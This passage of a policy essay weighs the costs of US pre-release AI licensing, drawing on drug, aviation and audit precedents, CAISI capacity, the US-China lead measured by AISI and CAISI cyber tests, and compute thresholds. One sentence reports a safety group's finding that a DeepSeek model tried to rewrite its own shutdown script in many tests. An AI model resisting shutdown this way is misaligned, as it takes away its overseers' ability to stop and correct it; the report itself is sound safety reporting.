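The loss could exceed a quarter. If sales start at zero and rise steadily until the rival arrives, total earnings grow with the square of the time available, so cutting 120 days to 90 reduces them by 44%. The window may also be shorter than four months. Fable 5 was Anthropic's newest model of its class for 84 days, and a 30-day delay would have taken up more than a third of that. But while officials review a model, its developer can do some of its own testing, prepare the launch and keep selling the previous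 model.

The summer's events show that a suspension does less harm to a developer when its rivals are held up too. The programmer Simon Willison judged GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of OpenAI's model, to be clearly in the same class as Anthropic's Fable 5. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, Willison (2026) gives his view that competition from Sol ruined Anthropic's plan to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and charge for use. Fable 5 was on public sale without this competitor for 11 days, three before its suspension and eight after it ended. If the government had left both companies alone and OpenAI had launched publicly on 26 June, Fable 5 would have had 17 days. Anthropic's model was offline for 19 days but lost only about six days of its lead, because the government delayed OpenAI's model too.

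When review delays every model by a month, no developer falls behind the others, but users still wait an extra month for each improvement. As long as developers can keep working on the next model during the review, every model arrives a month later and the gaps between them don't grow.

### What happened to new medicines

The best evidence that licensing can suppress innovation comes from drug regulation. Under a 1938 law, an American company could normally sell a new drug 60 days after applying, unless the FDA objected. Then thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly in Europe, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for more evidence. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval before selling it.

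The economist Sam Peltzman studied the law's consequences in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced about 40 new chemical compounds a year as drugs in the decade before the law, and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman estimated, from the earlier relationship between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs, that the figure would have stayed near 40 without the law. He found little sign that the law had reduced the share of ineffective drugs. He calculated that, overall, it hurt consumers about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

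Later researchers agreed that the number of new drugs had declined but disputed how much the law had contributed. New drugs were already becoming scarcer before 1962, and they also became scarcer in countries that had not passed the law. In 1978 the economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had lighter rules. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs for a given amount of research spending fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the American figure would otherwise have fallen threefold too, causes specific to the United States halved it. The law is the most obvious such cause, but a halving is a smaller effect than the sixfold fall that a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to it.

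Critics also objected that Peltzman's count gave a minor variation on an existing pill the same weight as a breakthrough. His doubts about whether the law had improved drugs look weaker in light of a long official review of medicines approved before 1962. By 1984 the FDA had judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Doctors had kept prescribing many of them for years, so the market had been slow to remove them.

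Peltzman's figures don't apply to AI, because most of the delay in developing a medicine comes from clinical trials. Researchers have to wait to see what happens to patients, but they can run thousands of tests on a model in a day. In both fields, though, officials may keep asking for more evidence. The same delay also does more damage to an AI company than to a drug company. A drug may have about 12 years of patent protection left when it reaches the market, and 30 days is less than 1% of that. Since 1984, drug companies have also been able to recover part of the time lost to trials and review by extending a patent, but AI developers have no comparable way to regain a lead.

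### More reviewers, faster decisions

The FDA's later history shows that approval is slow partly because there are too few reviewers. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees and spend the money on more reviewers, in return for a commitment to meet deadlines. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months to 14 between 1993 and 2001, according to Congress's audit office. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues concluded in 2003 that the number of staff affected approval times much more than whether fees or taxes paid for them.

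Faster approval could have increased the number of dangerous drugs on the market. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the fee laws had saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life through earlier access to medicines. They put the loss at no more than about 56,000 years, even if the laws were to blame for all the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. But Carpenter and other colleagues reported the same year that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed this result.

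The FDA's experience suggests that money can prevent most of the queues Sacks fears, but Congress would still have to decide what an AI examiner should do when a deadline is close and the test results are unclear.

### The employees who checked the 737 MAX

The FAA says that certifying an entirely new type of aircraft can take five to nine years. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX as a version of an existing type, which took about five years. The FAA delegated much of the work to Boeing's own employees. By November 2016, Boeing was responsible for 79 of the 91 plans for showing that the aircraft met the rules, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this system, overseen by an FAA office of about 45 people.

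During the FAA's review of the 737 MAX, Boeing gave more power to software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Key FAA staff did not fully understand the change when the agency approved the aircraft, and the software contributed to two later crashes. A developer that adjusts its model after examiners have begun testing creates the same problem, and AI developers make such adjustments much more often than aircraft manufacturers do.

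Regulators delegated checks to Boeing's engineers partly because the engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone in government, and checking all their work independently would have taken far longer. AI examiners would be under similar pressure. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to assign its own technical staff to work alongside government testers and to give them "a significant compute allocation". That would help a small office finish quickly, but it would also make the examiners depend on the company they were examining.

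Boeing put its costs from the 737 MAX grounding at more than $18 billion. Congress tightened the rules on delegating safety checks to manufacturers in 2020, and later versions of the aircraft took much longer to approve. At the end of 2025, the smallest version, the MAX 7, was still awaiting approval almost eight years after its first flight, partly because Boeing had to fix an engine de-icing system. Aviation regulators have a stable product and decades of accident investigations to learn from. AI examiners would have neither, so they would find it harder to know which checks they could safely leave to the developer.

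### How many models CAISI could examine

Congress set aside up to $10 million in the 2024 fiscal year for what is now CAISI. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including overheads, that would pay for about 40 people, while Britain's AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff. Ball wrote in June 2026 that CAISI's staff had also reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the time since Mythos appeared, and could not communicate with other agencies.

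Reviewing every frontier model before release would be a heavy workload. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic released six models (Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5) and OpenAI released three (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6). If all the developers covered by a licensing law released 30 models a year and each review took eight people four weeks, the reviews would take 960 person-weeks a year. An office of 40 people, each working 46 weeks a year, would have 1,840 person-weeks, so reviews would fill about half its time and the queues would be short. If only 20 of the 40 could test models, the office would have 920 person-weeks for reviews and its backlog would grow every year.

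CAISI tested both Fable 5's safeguards and GPT-5.6 within a few weeks that summer, which suggests that it can manage two urgent cases at about the same time. Nobody outside government knows how thorough the tests were or how much help CAISI had from other agencies.

Fees like those in the 1992 drug law could easily pay for a larger office. Even if each examiner cost $1 million a year, to compete with industry salaries, 100 examiners would cost $100 million a year, less than the roughly $185 million Anthropic took in per day in the third quarter. It would be harder to find 100 qualified people who didn't already work for a developer, and to persuade Congress to pay them many times what other civil servants earn.

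### Figures that would settle the question

The government probably already has some of the most useful data. Officials have had a framework for early access since August, and they must know when each developer submitted a model and when they finished reviewing it. Conner points out that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers. The government could publish the names and review dates of models already on sale without revealing how it tests them.

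Under a published standard, researchers could compare each developer's planned launch date, recorded before the review, with the actual one. They would need the longest delays as well as the median, because a company that usually waits 20 days but occasionally waits 200 cannot plan a launch. They would also need to separate the time a model spent with examiners from the time the developer spent fixing the problems they found. If the law had a threshold, researchers could compare developers just above and just below it to see whether the covered companies released fewer models or released them later.

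Refusal rates would take longer to interpret. If examiners refused 5% of models on average, there would still be about a one-in-five chance of seeing no refusals in the first 30 reviews. A low rate could mean that the review was too lenient, that developers fixed their models before applying, or that they withheld the risky ones. Telling these apart would require the agency to publish the changes it demanded, the applications that developers withdrew and any serious incidents involving models it had approved.

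## Whether American rules would help China

Fox Business reported that on 8 June 2026 Sacks warned that overregulation could make America lose its lead over China in AI, which he put at six to nine months. On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and in a post the next day Sacks called its results "concerning". He complained that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push to have federal agencies approve models in advance, while the rest of the world "won't play by our rules". Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* interprets the post as a reply to Anthropic's June proposal. On that reading, K3 is an example of China's progress while America sets up an approval process that China will never have to follow.

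The argument works only if the American lead is short, Chinese developers face no similar constraints, and approval slows American developers enough to matter.

K3's best results came from Arena, a site where people compare the work of two models without knowing which is which. K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to become the first Chinese model to lead Arena's ranking for front-end code, the part of a website that users see. In Arena's broader text ranking, it placed above Opus 4.8 at roughly 40% lower cost. K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests of reasoning, coding and office work, three points below Fable 5 and at about a fifth of the cost, according to Cross (2026), in *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index*. Moonshot published the model's weights on 27 July.

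### How long the lead is

CAISI's tests give some support to Sacks's estimate. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) examined an open-weight model that another Beijing company released in June. The model's general abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

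The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos Preview 93%. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private so that developers cannot train on it, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. A weaker model can look almost as good as the best models on a test they have nearly mastered.

CAISI is part of a government that would like American models to be ahead, but Britain's AISI reached similar figures for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

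*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the Chinese model K3 well behind the best American models at exploiting software flaws. A few weeks earlier, in late June, Axios had reported that two security evaluations found Chinese systems level with the best American models on cybersecurity. The joint assessment used 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser, and scored how far each model got towards exploiting them. K3 scored 32%, while the top American models averaged 76%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The best American models achieved the most serious outcome, making the target run the attacker's own code, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 achieved it for none.

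K3 also attempted the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI had set for Mythos. It reached step 17 on average, about as far as Opus 4.6, and finished the attack once in ten attempts. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average. The institutes had switched off some of the American models' safeguards for these tests, so the results compare what the models can do rather than what a customer could get from them.

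Moonshot released an improved model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither completed the hardest one. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July, although the hacking ability of models that anyone can download had risen considerably.

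| Chinese model | Comparable American model | What the test covered | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | General abilities, CAISI | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Hacking, CAISI; short hacking tasks, AISI | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Simulated network attacks, AISI | Almost 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Newer simulated networks, AISI | 4 to 5 months |

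General rankings change more. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index in October, behind Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53. By early December its score was 46 to 47, which put it 11 to 12 points behind the leaders, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The model's weights were fixed, so the index itself must have changed for the score to fall. American companies had also released stronger models by then. Sacks's alarm in July and any relief in December both rest on rankings taken just after one side had released something.

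Together, the tests suggest a lead of about four to seven months at the end of 2026, a little shorter than Sacks said in June. The tests cover only released models, and nobody outside the companies and perhaps their governments can compare the unreleased ones.

### Why the gap narrowed

Gary Marcus replied on 24 July with *An open letter to David Sacks*. He agreed that China was closing the gap but denied that too much regulation of AI was the reason. He wanted the United States to consider working with China instead of starting a new cold war.

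The dates support Marcus. AISI's estimate of the gap shrank between 2025 and June 2026, when no American company needed approval to release a model. The government first intervened on 12 June, 34 days before K3 appeared, and Moonshot could hardly have designed and trained such a large model in that time. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were both back on sale by the day of K3's release, and K3 beat them in Arena's coding test without help from a regulator. But Sacks is also predicting what a licence would do, and the past absence of regulation can't show whether he is right.

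The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, may explain K3's weakness at hacking. This explanation is disputed, but it would make sense because American models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves a copier few answers to learn from.

American companies and security agencies stepped up their efforts against distillation in the late summer, and the leading Chinese developers then released no major model for about two months. Many people took the pause as proof that Chinese companies had been copying. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary on the Chinese site ifeng, replies that K3.1 Pro improved on K3 despite the new defences, and cites Moonshot's explanation that K3's gains came from its own design. Neither inference is strong, because K3.1 Pro arrived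 99 days after K3, an ordinary interval between models, and was a further-trained version of a model Moonshot already had.

Chinese developers are also short of chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the limited supply makes it hard for Chinese startups to serve users while training their next models.

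EconoTimes reported in late November that American limits on computing power could lengthen the time between Moonshot's major releases from six months to 12 or more. If that is right, enforcing the chip controls would affect the American lead far more than a month of pre-release review would. Krishnan and Sacks could reasonably answer that the government should not waste the advantage the chips provide.

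### China's own approval rules

Chinese companies already need something close to a licence for their services at home. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company whose public service in mainland China could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which in practice means getting approval. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and others by asking them batches of questions. An employee of one company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the process had taken months.

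Chinese officials mainly check models for speech the government forbids. A technical standard published in 2024 lists 31 risks, including content that undermines state power or national unity, discrimination, and breaches of privacy and copyright. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones, so a developer can't pass by making it refuse everything. The standard sets no comparable pass mark for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, the risks that worry American supporters of a veto.

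These rules don't apply to organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company can therefore publish weights for foreign users without the review that its chatbot at home must pass. The Chinese state could still stop such a release. Webster infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 an unacceptable risk. He describes a government that wants both openness and control but has not decided how to balance them. Open models bring Chinese companies attention and investment, and they ease the chip shortage because customers can run the models on their own hardware.

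In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought Chinese policy might be about to change. The export rules that China proposed on 16 October were fairly gentle. They would cover large models trained with more than 10^26 operations, models with more than two trillion parameters, and those among the ten most capable in the world. But open-source technology would get a licence automatically once the company reported it, and access to a model through an app or website would not count as an export. An account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV reported this and added that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already obtained their rights to release and license models abroad (*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026). *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the government mainly wants oversight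 of transfers of the underlying technology. K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would be covered but would get a licence automatically.

Some Chinese companies have begun to restrict their own releases. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approval to release a model's weights, even if the model has been approved for its online service. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that about a week earlier, the safety organisation Concordia AI had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them. Anyone who downloads the weights runs the model without those safeguards. MiniMax says it removed some capabilities from the public version of its new M4 model and will offer them only to selected Chinese research institutions, according to Ma's article in the state-owned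 Global Times, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (2026).

Moonshot says it deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). AISI nevertheless found that the model matched Mythos 5 at attacking networks and did not refuse a single task. Voluntary restraint by Chinese companies deserves about as much trust as voluntary restraint by American ones.

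Sacks is therefore right that China will not adopt American safety rules and that China's own rules barely slow the release of open weights. But Chinese developers do face approval requirements, and they narrowed the gap with their American rivals while under a mandatory political review that those rivals did not have.

The argument from China also applies to product liability, which Sacks prefers to a licence. Liability would cost American companies money that Moonshot might never have to pay. According to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, China's Supreme People's Court uses a fault-based approach for AI software, under which harm alone does not make the provider liable. If foreign companies' freedom from a rule were enough reason to reject it, Sacks would have to reject liability too, so it is better to compare how much each rule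 costs.

### A 30-day wait and a six-month lead

Suppose an American company finishes a new model every 90 days, and a Chinese company matches each one 180 days after it is finished. Without review, the American models come out on days 0, 90 and 180. With a 30-day review, they come out on days 30, 120 and 210. Each model is 30 days late, but the delay doesn't accumulate, because the company builds the next model while officials examine the last. The American lead in public models falls from 180 days to 150 and stays there.

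The delay accumulates only if each review also slows work on the next model. This might happen because the company has less revenue to spend on computing, or because it learns later from its users where the model fails. The Chinese company would need about 13 years to catch up if every review set the next model back by three days, and about three years if the setback were 15 days. A 30-day review would probably cause a setback closer to three days than to 15, since a developer keeps selling its previous model and can raise money against future sales. The short suspensions of 2026 did not visibly slow the pace of releases.

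Any delay matters more when the American lead is shorter. A 30-day review would use up a sixth of a six-month lead, or a quarter of a four-month one. A 90-day review would use up half of a six-month lead, or three-quarters of a four-month one, and a review with no deadline could use up the whole lead in either case. Sacks's argument is therefore much stronger against a slow or open-ended licensing review than against a short one with a fixed deadline.

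Even then, only the lead in publicly available models shrinks. During a review, the developer can still use the new model for its own research, and the government can use it for defence. If a Chinese company relies on distillation, it would also have to wait 30 days longer to copy the new model's answers, so the lead might not shrink at all.

The objection applies more strongly to Amodei's November proposal for a 60-to-90-day wait before a much more capable model can help build its successors. Researchers could keep working with the previous model, but the wait would directly slow the work that produces the next one. If AI is already doubling the pace of that work at Anthropic, as METR estimates, the lost progress could be considerable, and no Chinese company would have to wait.

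The United States could also lose the race by losing customers. Axios reported that use of Chinese open models surged during the June restrictions on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. It linked the surge to companies' efforts to cut costs. K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Opus 5.5 for the same amount of text, so price would attract customers to Chinese models whether or not American models had to wait for approval. A delay could still push some customers to try a Chinese model, and a company that has rebuilt its software around a cheaper model may not switch back.

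### Models beyond the reach of American law

An American licence cannot stop Moonshot from publishing a model. Congress could forbid American companies to host an unapproved one, but criminals could still download it. This weakens the case for a licence because refusing to license an American model keeps a capability away from attackers only until a foreign developer releases something similar. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that a successful attack with K3.1 Pro cost about $42 in AISI's December tests. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5, but about five months after its release, anyone with enough hardware could run a model that did as well on those tests.

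A five-month lead can still be useful. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Whether a licence adds to that time or wastes it depends on who can use the model during the review. If a Chinese equivalent will arrive 150 days after an American model's planned launch, a 30-day delay leaves ordinary defenders only 120 days with the American model before attackers have its equal. Defenders given access during the review lose no time, and attackers who would have abused the American model have to wait. A review that shuts out everyone, as the June directive did at first, wastes preparation time, which is the main benefit of being ahead.

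The same reasoning is less reassuring for biology, where defenders need much longer than five months to prepare. An American veto on dangerous biological models would achieve little unless China also stopped its developers from publishing them. Some supporters of a veto, including Amodei, therefore also want an understanding with China. The United States would be in an awkward position in those talks if its own companies had accepted no limits.

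### What would settle the question

AISI and CAISI could repeat their comparisons, using the same tests, for a year before and a year after any American approval rule took effect. If the lead fell by about the length of the review and then held steady, the rule would have caused a single delay. If the lead kept falling with each new model, Sacks would have good evidence that review was slowing development. The estimates would first have to become more precise, because AISI's current range is three months wide, which is too wide to detect a 30-day change.

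Researchers would also have to separate the effect of the rule from the effects of chip controls and distillation. The timing of Chinese releases would be a useful sign. If they were delayed whenever American releases were, Chinese developers would appear to be following American models rather than racing them.

Unreleased models are a better measure of the race than released ones, and the government could ask American developers to let CAISI test theirs regularly. In China, the development to watch is whether DeepSeek's new policy or the final export rules ever keep a leading model's weights from being published. If that happened, China would have imposed the kind of approval requirement that Sacks says it never will.

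## Whether the rules would protect the largest companies

An American approval rule could also change which companies compete inside the United States. Sacks says it would favour Anthropic and OpenAI over everyone else. He has made this charge in several versions since October 2025, and they describe different harms. An expensive rule could keep small companies out of the market, while an agreement between the leading companies to slow down could keep prices high even if anyone could enter.

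### From capture to cartel

In his first attack, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* traces the accusation to California's SB 53, which Anthropic was the only major AI company to support publicly. OpenAI said only after the bill passed that it could "live with it". Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said that Anthropic would have preferred a federal law but Congress was slow, and that simple rules with thresholds protecting start-ups could help the whole industry.

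SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If smaller rivals had to obey them too, the law would be a good way for the leading companies to burden those rivals, because the leaders would have to change little to comply. When it endorsed the bill, Anthropic said that it and many other frontier developers already did most of what it required. Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's claim that such laws shield them. They have some grounds, because SB 53 places lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents, on anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue.

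The dispute resumed in August 2026, when Sacks said on *All-In* that Anthropic was using fear to obtain rules that only it could easily meet. Amodei replied that the effect of regulation depends on what it contains. Kahn quotes him as saying that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" and help smaller ones, usually by exempting companies below a certain revenue or training cost.

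In September, after Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver, Sacks told the leading AI companies to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", Constantin reports. By October he was again concerned with start-ups. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some ideas in Anthropic's leaked draft "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but he thought the draft as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

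On 30 November, after Amodei's second essay on pacing, David Sacks objected that a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations is about 100 times below the leading models, which take roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He argued that smaller companies and independent developers would then have to pay for safeguards that richer companies can easily afford.

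### What 10^25 operations amounts to

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it learned from can estimate the computation. The size is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much work again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

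training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^25, operations, just over the threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. DeepSeek-V3, also from 2024, had 671 billion parameters but used 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. The formula leaves out later training by trial and error, which can add substantially to the total.

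A start-up can afford a training run of 10^25 operations. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the run takes about seven million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs $14 million, compared with $1.4 billion for a run of 10^27. Staff and failed experiments cost extra, but Sacks is right that the richest laboratories are no longer the only ones that can afford a run of 10^25.

However, a model trained with a hundredth of the computation isn't necessarily far less capable. If developers get five times as much from each operation every year, the rate Ball uses, they need less than three years to do with 10^25 operations what now takes 10^27. A threshold near today's largest runs would soon miss models as capable as the ones that worry people now. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, regardless of the developer's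 revenue, so American developers who sell there already have to track whether their models exceed that threshold.

A law must also say whose training operations count toward a developer's total. Suppose a start-up spends a few thousand dollars adapting a published model that took 10^26 operations to train. If the law adds the original training to the start-up's own, the start-up counts as a frontier developer.

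### Three invented companies

The threshold Sacks attacked is one of two conditions in the test Anthropic proposed in June. To meet the other, a company must have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on research. The table shows how the test would apply to three hypothetical companies, assuming compliance would cost each of them $5 million a year.

| | Start-up | Mid-sized open-weight developer | Leading laboratory |
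|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run (operations) | 1.02 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 10^27 |
| Annual AI revenue | $40 million | $150 million | $60 billion |
| Annual research spending | $200 million | $1.2 billion | $30 billion |
| Would a rule based on computation alone apply? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would Anthropic's June test apply? | No | Yes, because of its research spending | Yes |
| $5 million as a share of revenue | 12.5% | 3.3% | 0.008% |

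Sacks's objection is strong against a rule based on computation alone, which would cost the start-up an eighth of its revenue and the laboratory a negligible share. However, the start-up owes nothing under the June test.

The open-weight developer is a better example for him. It earns little because it gives its models away, and the June test covers it only because it spends heavily on research. It also puts pressure on the laboratory's prices. A rule that let the government restrict models already in use would be especially hard for this company to follow, because it can't recall its weights.

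Cesar Fernandez, who handles state policy for Anthropic, told WIRED it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold" of $500 million in revenue. WIRED replied that a few promising startups arguably could, now that building a competitive model costs billions of dollars. In *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, The Next Web also expected the June test to apply to only a small number of companies.

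Sacks's November objection therefore depends on whether Amodei kept the revenue and research-spending tests. It is wrong for almost every start-up if he kept them, and largely right if he dropped them. The public accounts don't settle the question. Amodei called his essay "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". Parekh's summary of its five principles includes a preference for thresholds based on what models can do over limits on computation, but doesn't mention revenue or research spending. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes rules for all frontier AI companies. Neither account shows that Amodei dropped the tests.

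### How the burden changes over time

The revenue and research-spending thresholds also limit how large a fixed compliance cost can be relative to a company's finances. A company that has just passed $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of it on a $5 million compliance bill, and one that has just passed $1 billion in research spending would spend 0.5% of that budget. If compliance cost $50 million, the shares would be 10% and 5%, enough to matter to a company that was losing money.

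Publicly traded American companies have faced a similar imbalance. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened checks on their accounts after the Enron scandal. Congress's audit office found that in 2004 companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while companies worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest companies from the most expensive audit requirement.

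An exemption can give smaller companies an advantage. If the laboratory has to wait 30 days for a review and the start-up doesn't, the start-up gets a month to win customers with a comparable model. This is the effect Amodei says he wants. But a company that outgrows the exemption takes on the whole cost at once. With a profit margin of 20%, it would need another $25 million in revenue to pay a $5 million bill. The economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in 2016 that an unusually large number of French companies stopped growing just short of 50 employees, the size at which many labour rules begin to apply. An AI company whose revenue doubles every year is less likely to limit its growth to save a few million dollars.

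As computing gets cheaper, the threshold of 10^25 will exclude fewer developers. If the price halves every two years, the $14 million run will cost $3.5 million in four years. Small companies would then rely almost entirely on the money tests for protection. Anthropic would adjust the $500 million for inflation, but AI revenue is growing much faster than prices. A large software company that trained a modest model for its own products could meet both the computing and money tests without coming near the frontier. Sacks's phrase "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration if he means start-ups, but it could eventually be true of large, established software companies.

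Congress has made the mistake of letting a rule aimed at a few people reach many more. It created a minimum tax in 1969 after learning that 155 high-income households had paid no income tax, but it didn't index the later version for inflation until 2013, by which time about four million taxpayers owed it. Congress did narrow a rule for banks. A 2010 law imposed stricter supervision on banks with more than $50 billion in assets, and in 2018 Congress raised that threshold to $250 billion.

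Anthropic proposes that a government agency review the criteria every year. LawAI warned the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models that provisions for updating thresholds tend to drop out of bills when nobody champions them. It also warned that an outdated threshold can both miss dangerous models and burden harmless ones. The review could also hurt small companies. If the agency replaced only the computing threshold with one based on capabilities, the start-up in the table would still be exempt, but if it replaced the money tests as well, the start-up would have to comply as soon as it built a sufficiently capable model.

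The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed applying the rules according to a company's total spending on AI research or computing. That would make the argument over 10^25 unnecessary, and it answers Ball's complaint that computation is a poor guide to a model's abilities. But any exemption for small companies has the same drawback. The start-up in the table might build a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and the law would not apply to it. People who want to protect competition and people who want to stop dangerous models will disagree about whether to exempt that company, whatever the threshold measures.

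### What happened in other industries

The best-studied recent example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside companies that supplied them with services such as advertising and visitor counts. A week after the law took effect, the websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining most.

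Economists usually measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the results. Four companies with 25% each score 2,500. If one grew to 70% and the others shrank to 10% each, the score would be 5,200.

By the end of 2018, the overall rise in concentration had disappeared, but concentration remained higher in advertising, the category regulators examined most closely. The websites may have cut back out of caution and returned to their earlier practices when few fines followed. If so, a strictly enforced law might concentrate a market for longer.

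Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found a more lasting effect when they examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of the apps to leave, and that the number of new ones fell by half. Google was removing low-quality apps during the same period, so the fall in new apps is the better evidence of the law's effect.

Both studies support Sacks's general point that compliance costs can favour large companies. They are less relevant to Anthropic's June proposal, because the GDPR applies to businesses of almost every size and the proposal would exempt small ones. The GDPR is much more similar to a rule based on computation alone.

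A licence requirement can shut out new competitors completely, as it did for American airlines. From 1938 to 1978, a company needed permission from the Civil Aeronautics Board to fly scheduled routes between states. Between 1950 and 1974, the board received 79 applications to start such an airline and granted none, largely because it considered whether the public needed another one. After Congress opened the market in 1978, dozens of new airlines started flying, although each still needed a safety certificate from the FAA. Safety approval therefore left room for competition once officials no longer decided how many airlines there should be. An AI law could reduce this danger by forbidding the licensing authority to consider how a new model would affect existing companies.

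### An agreement to slow down

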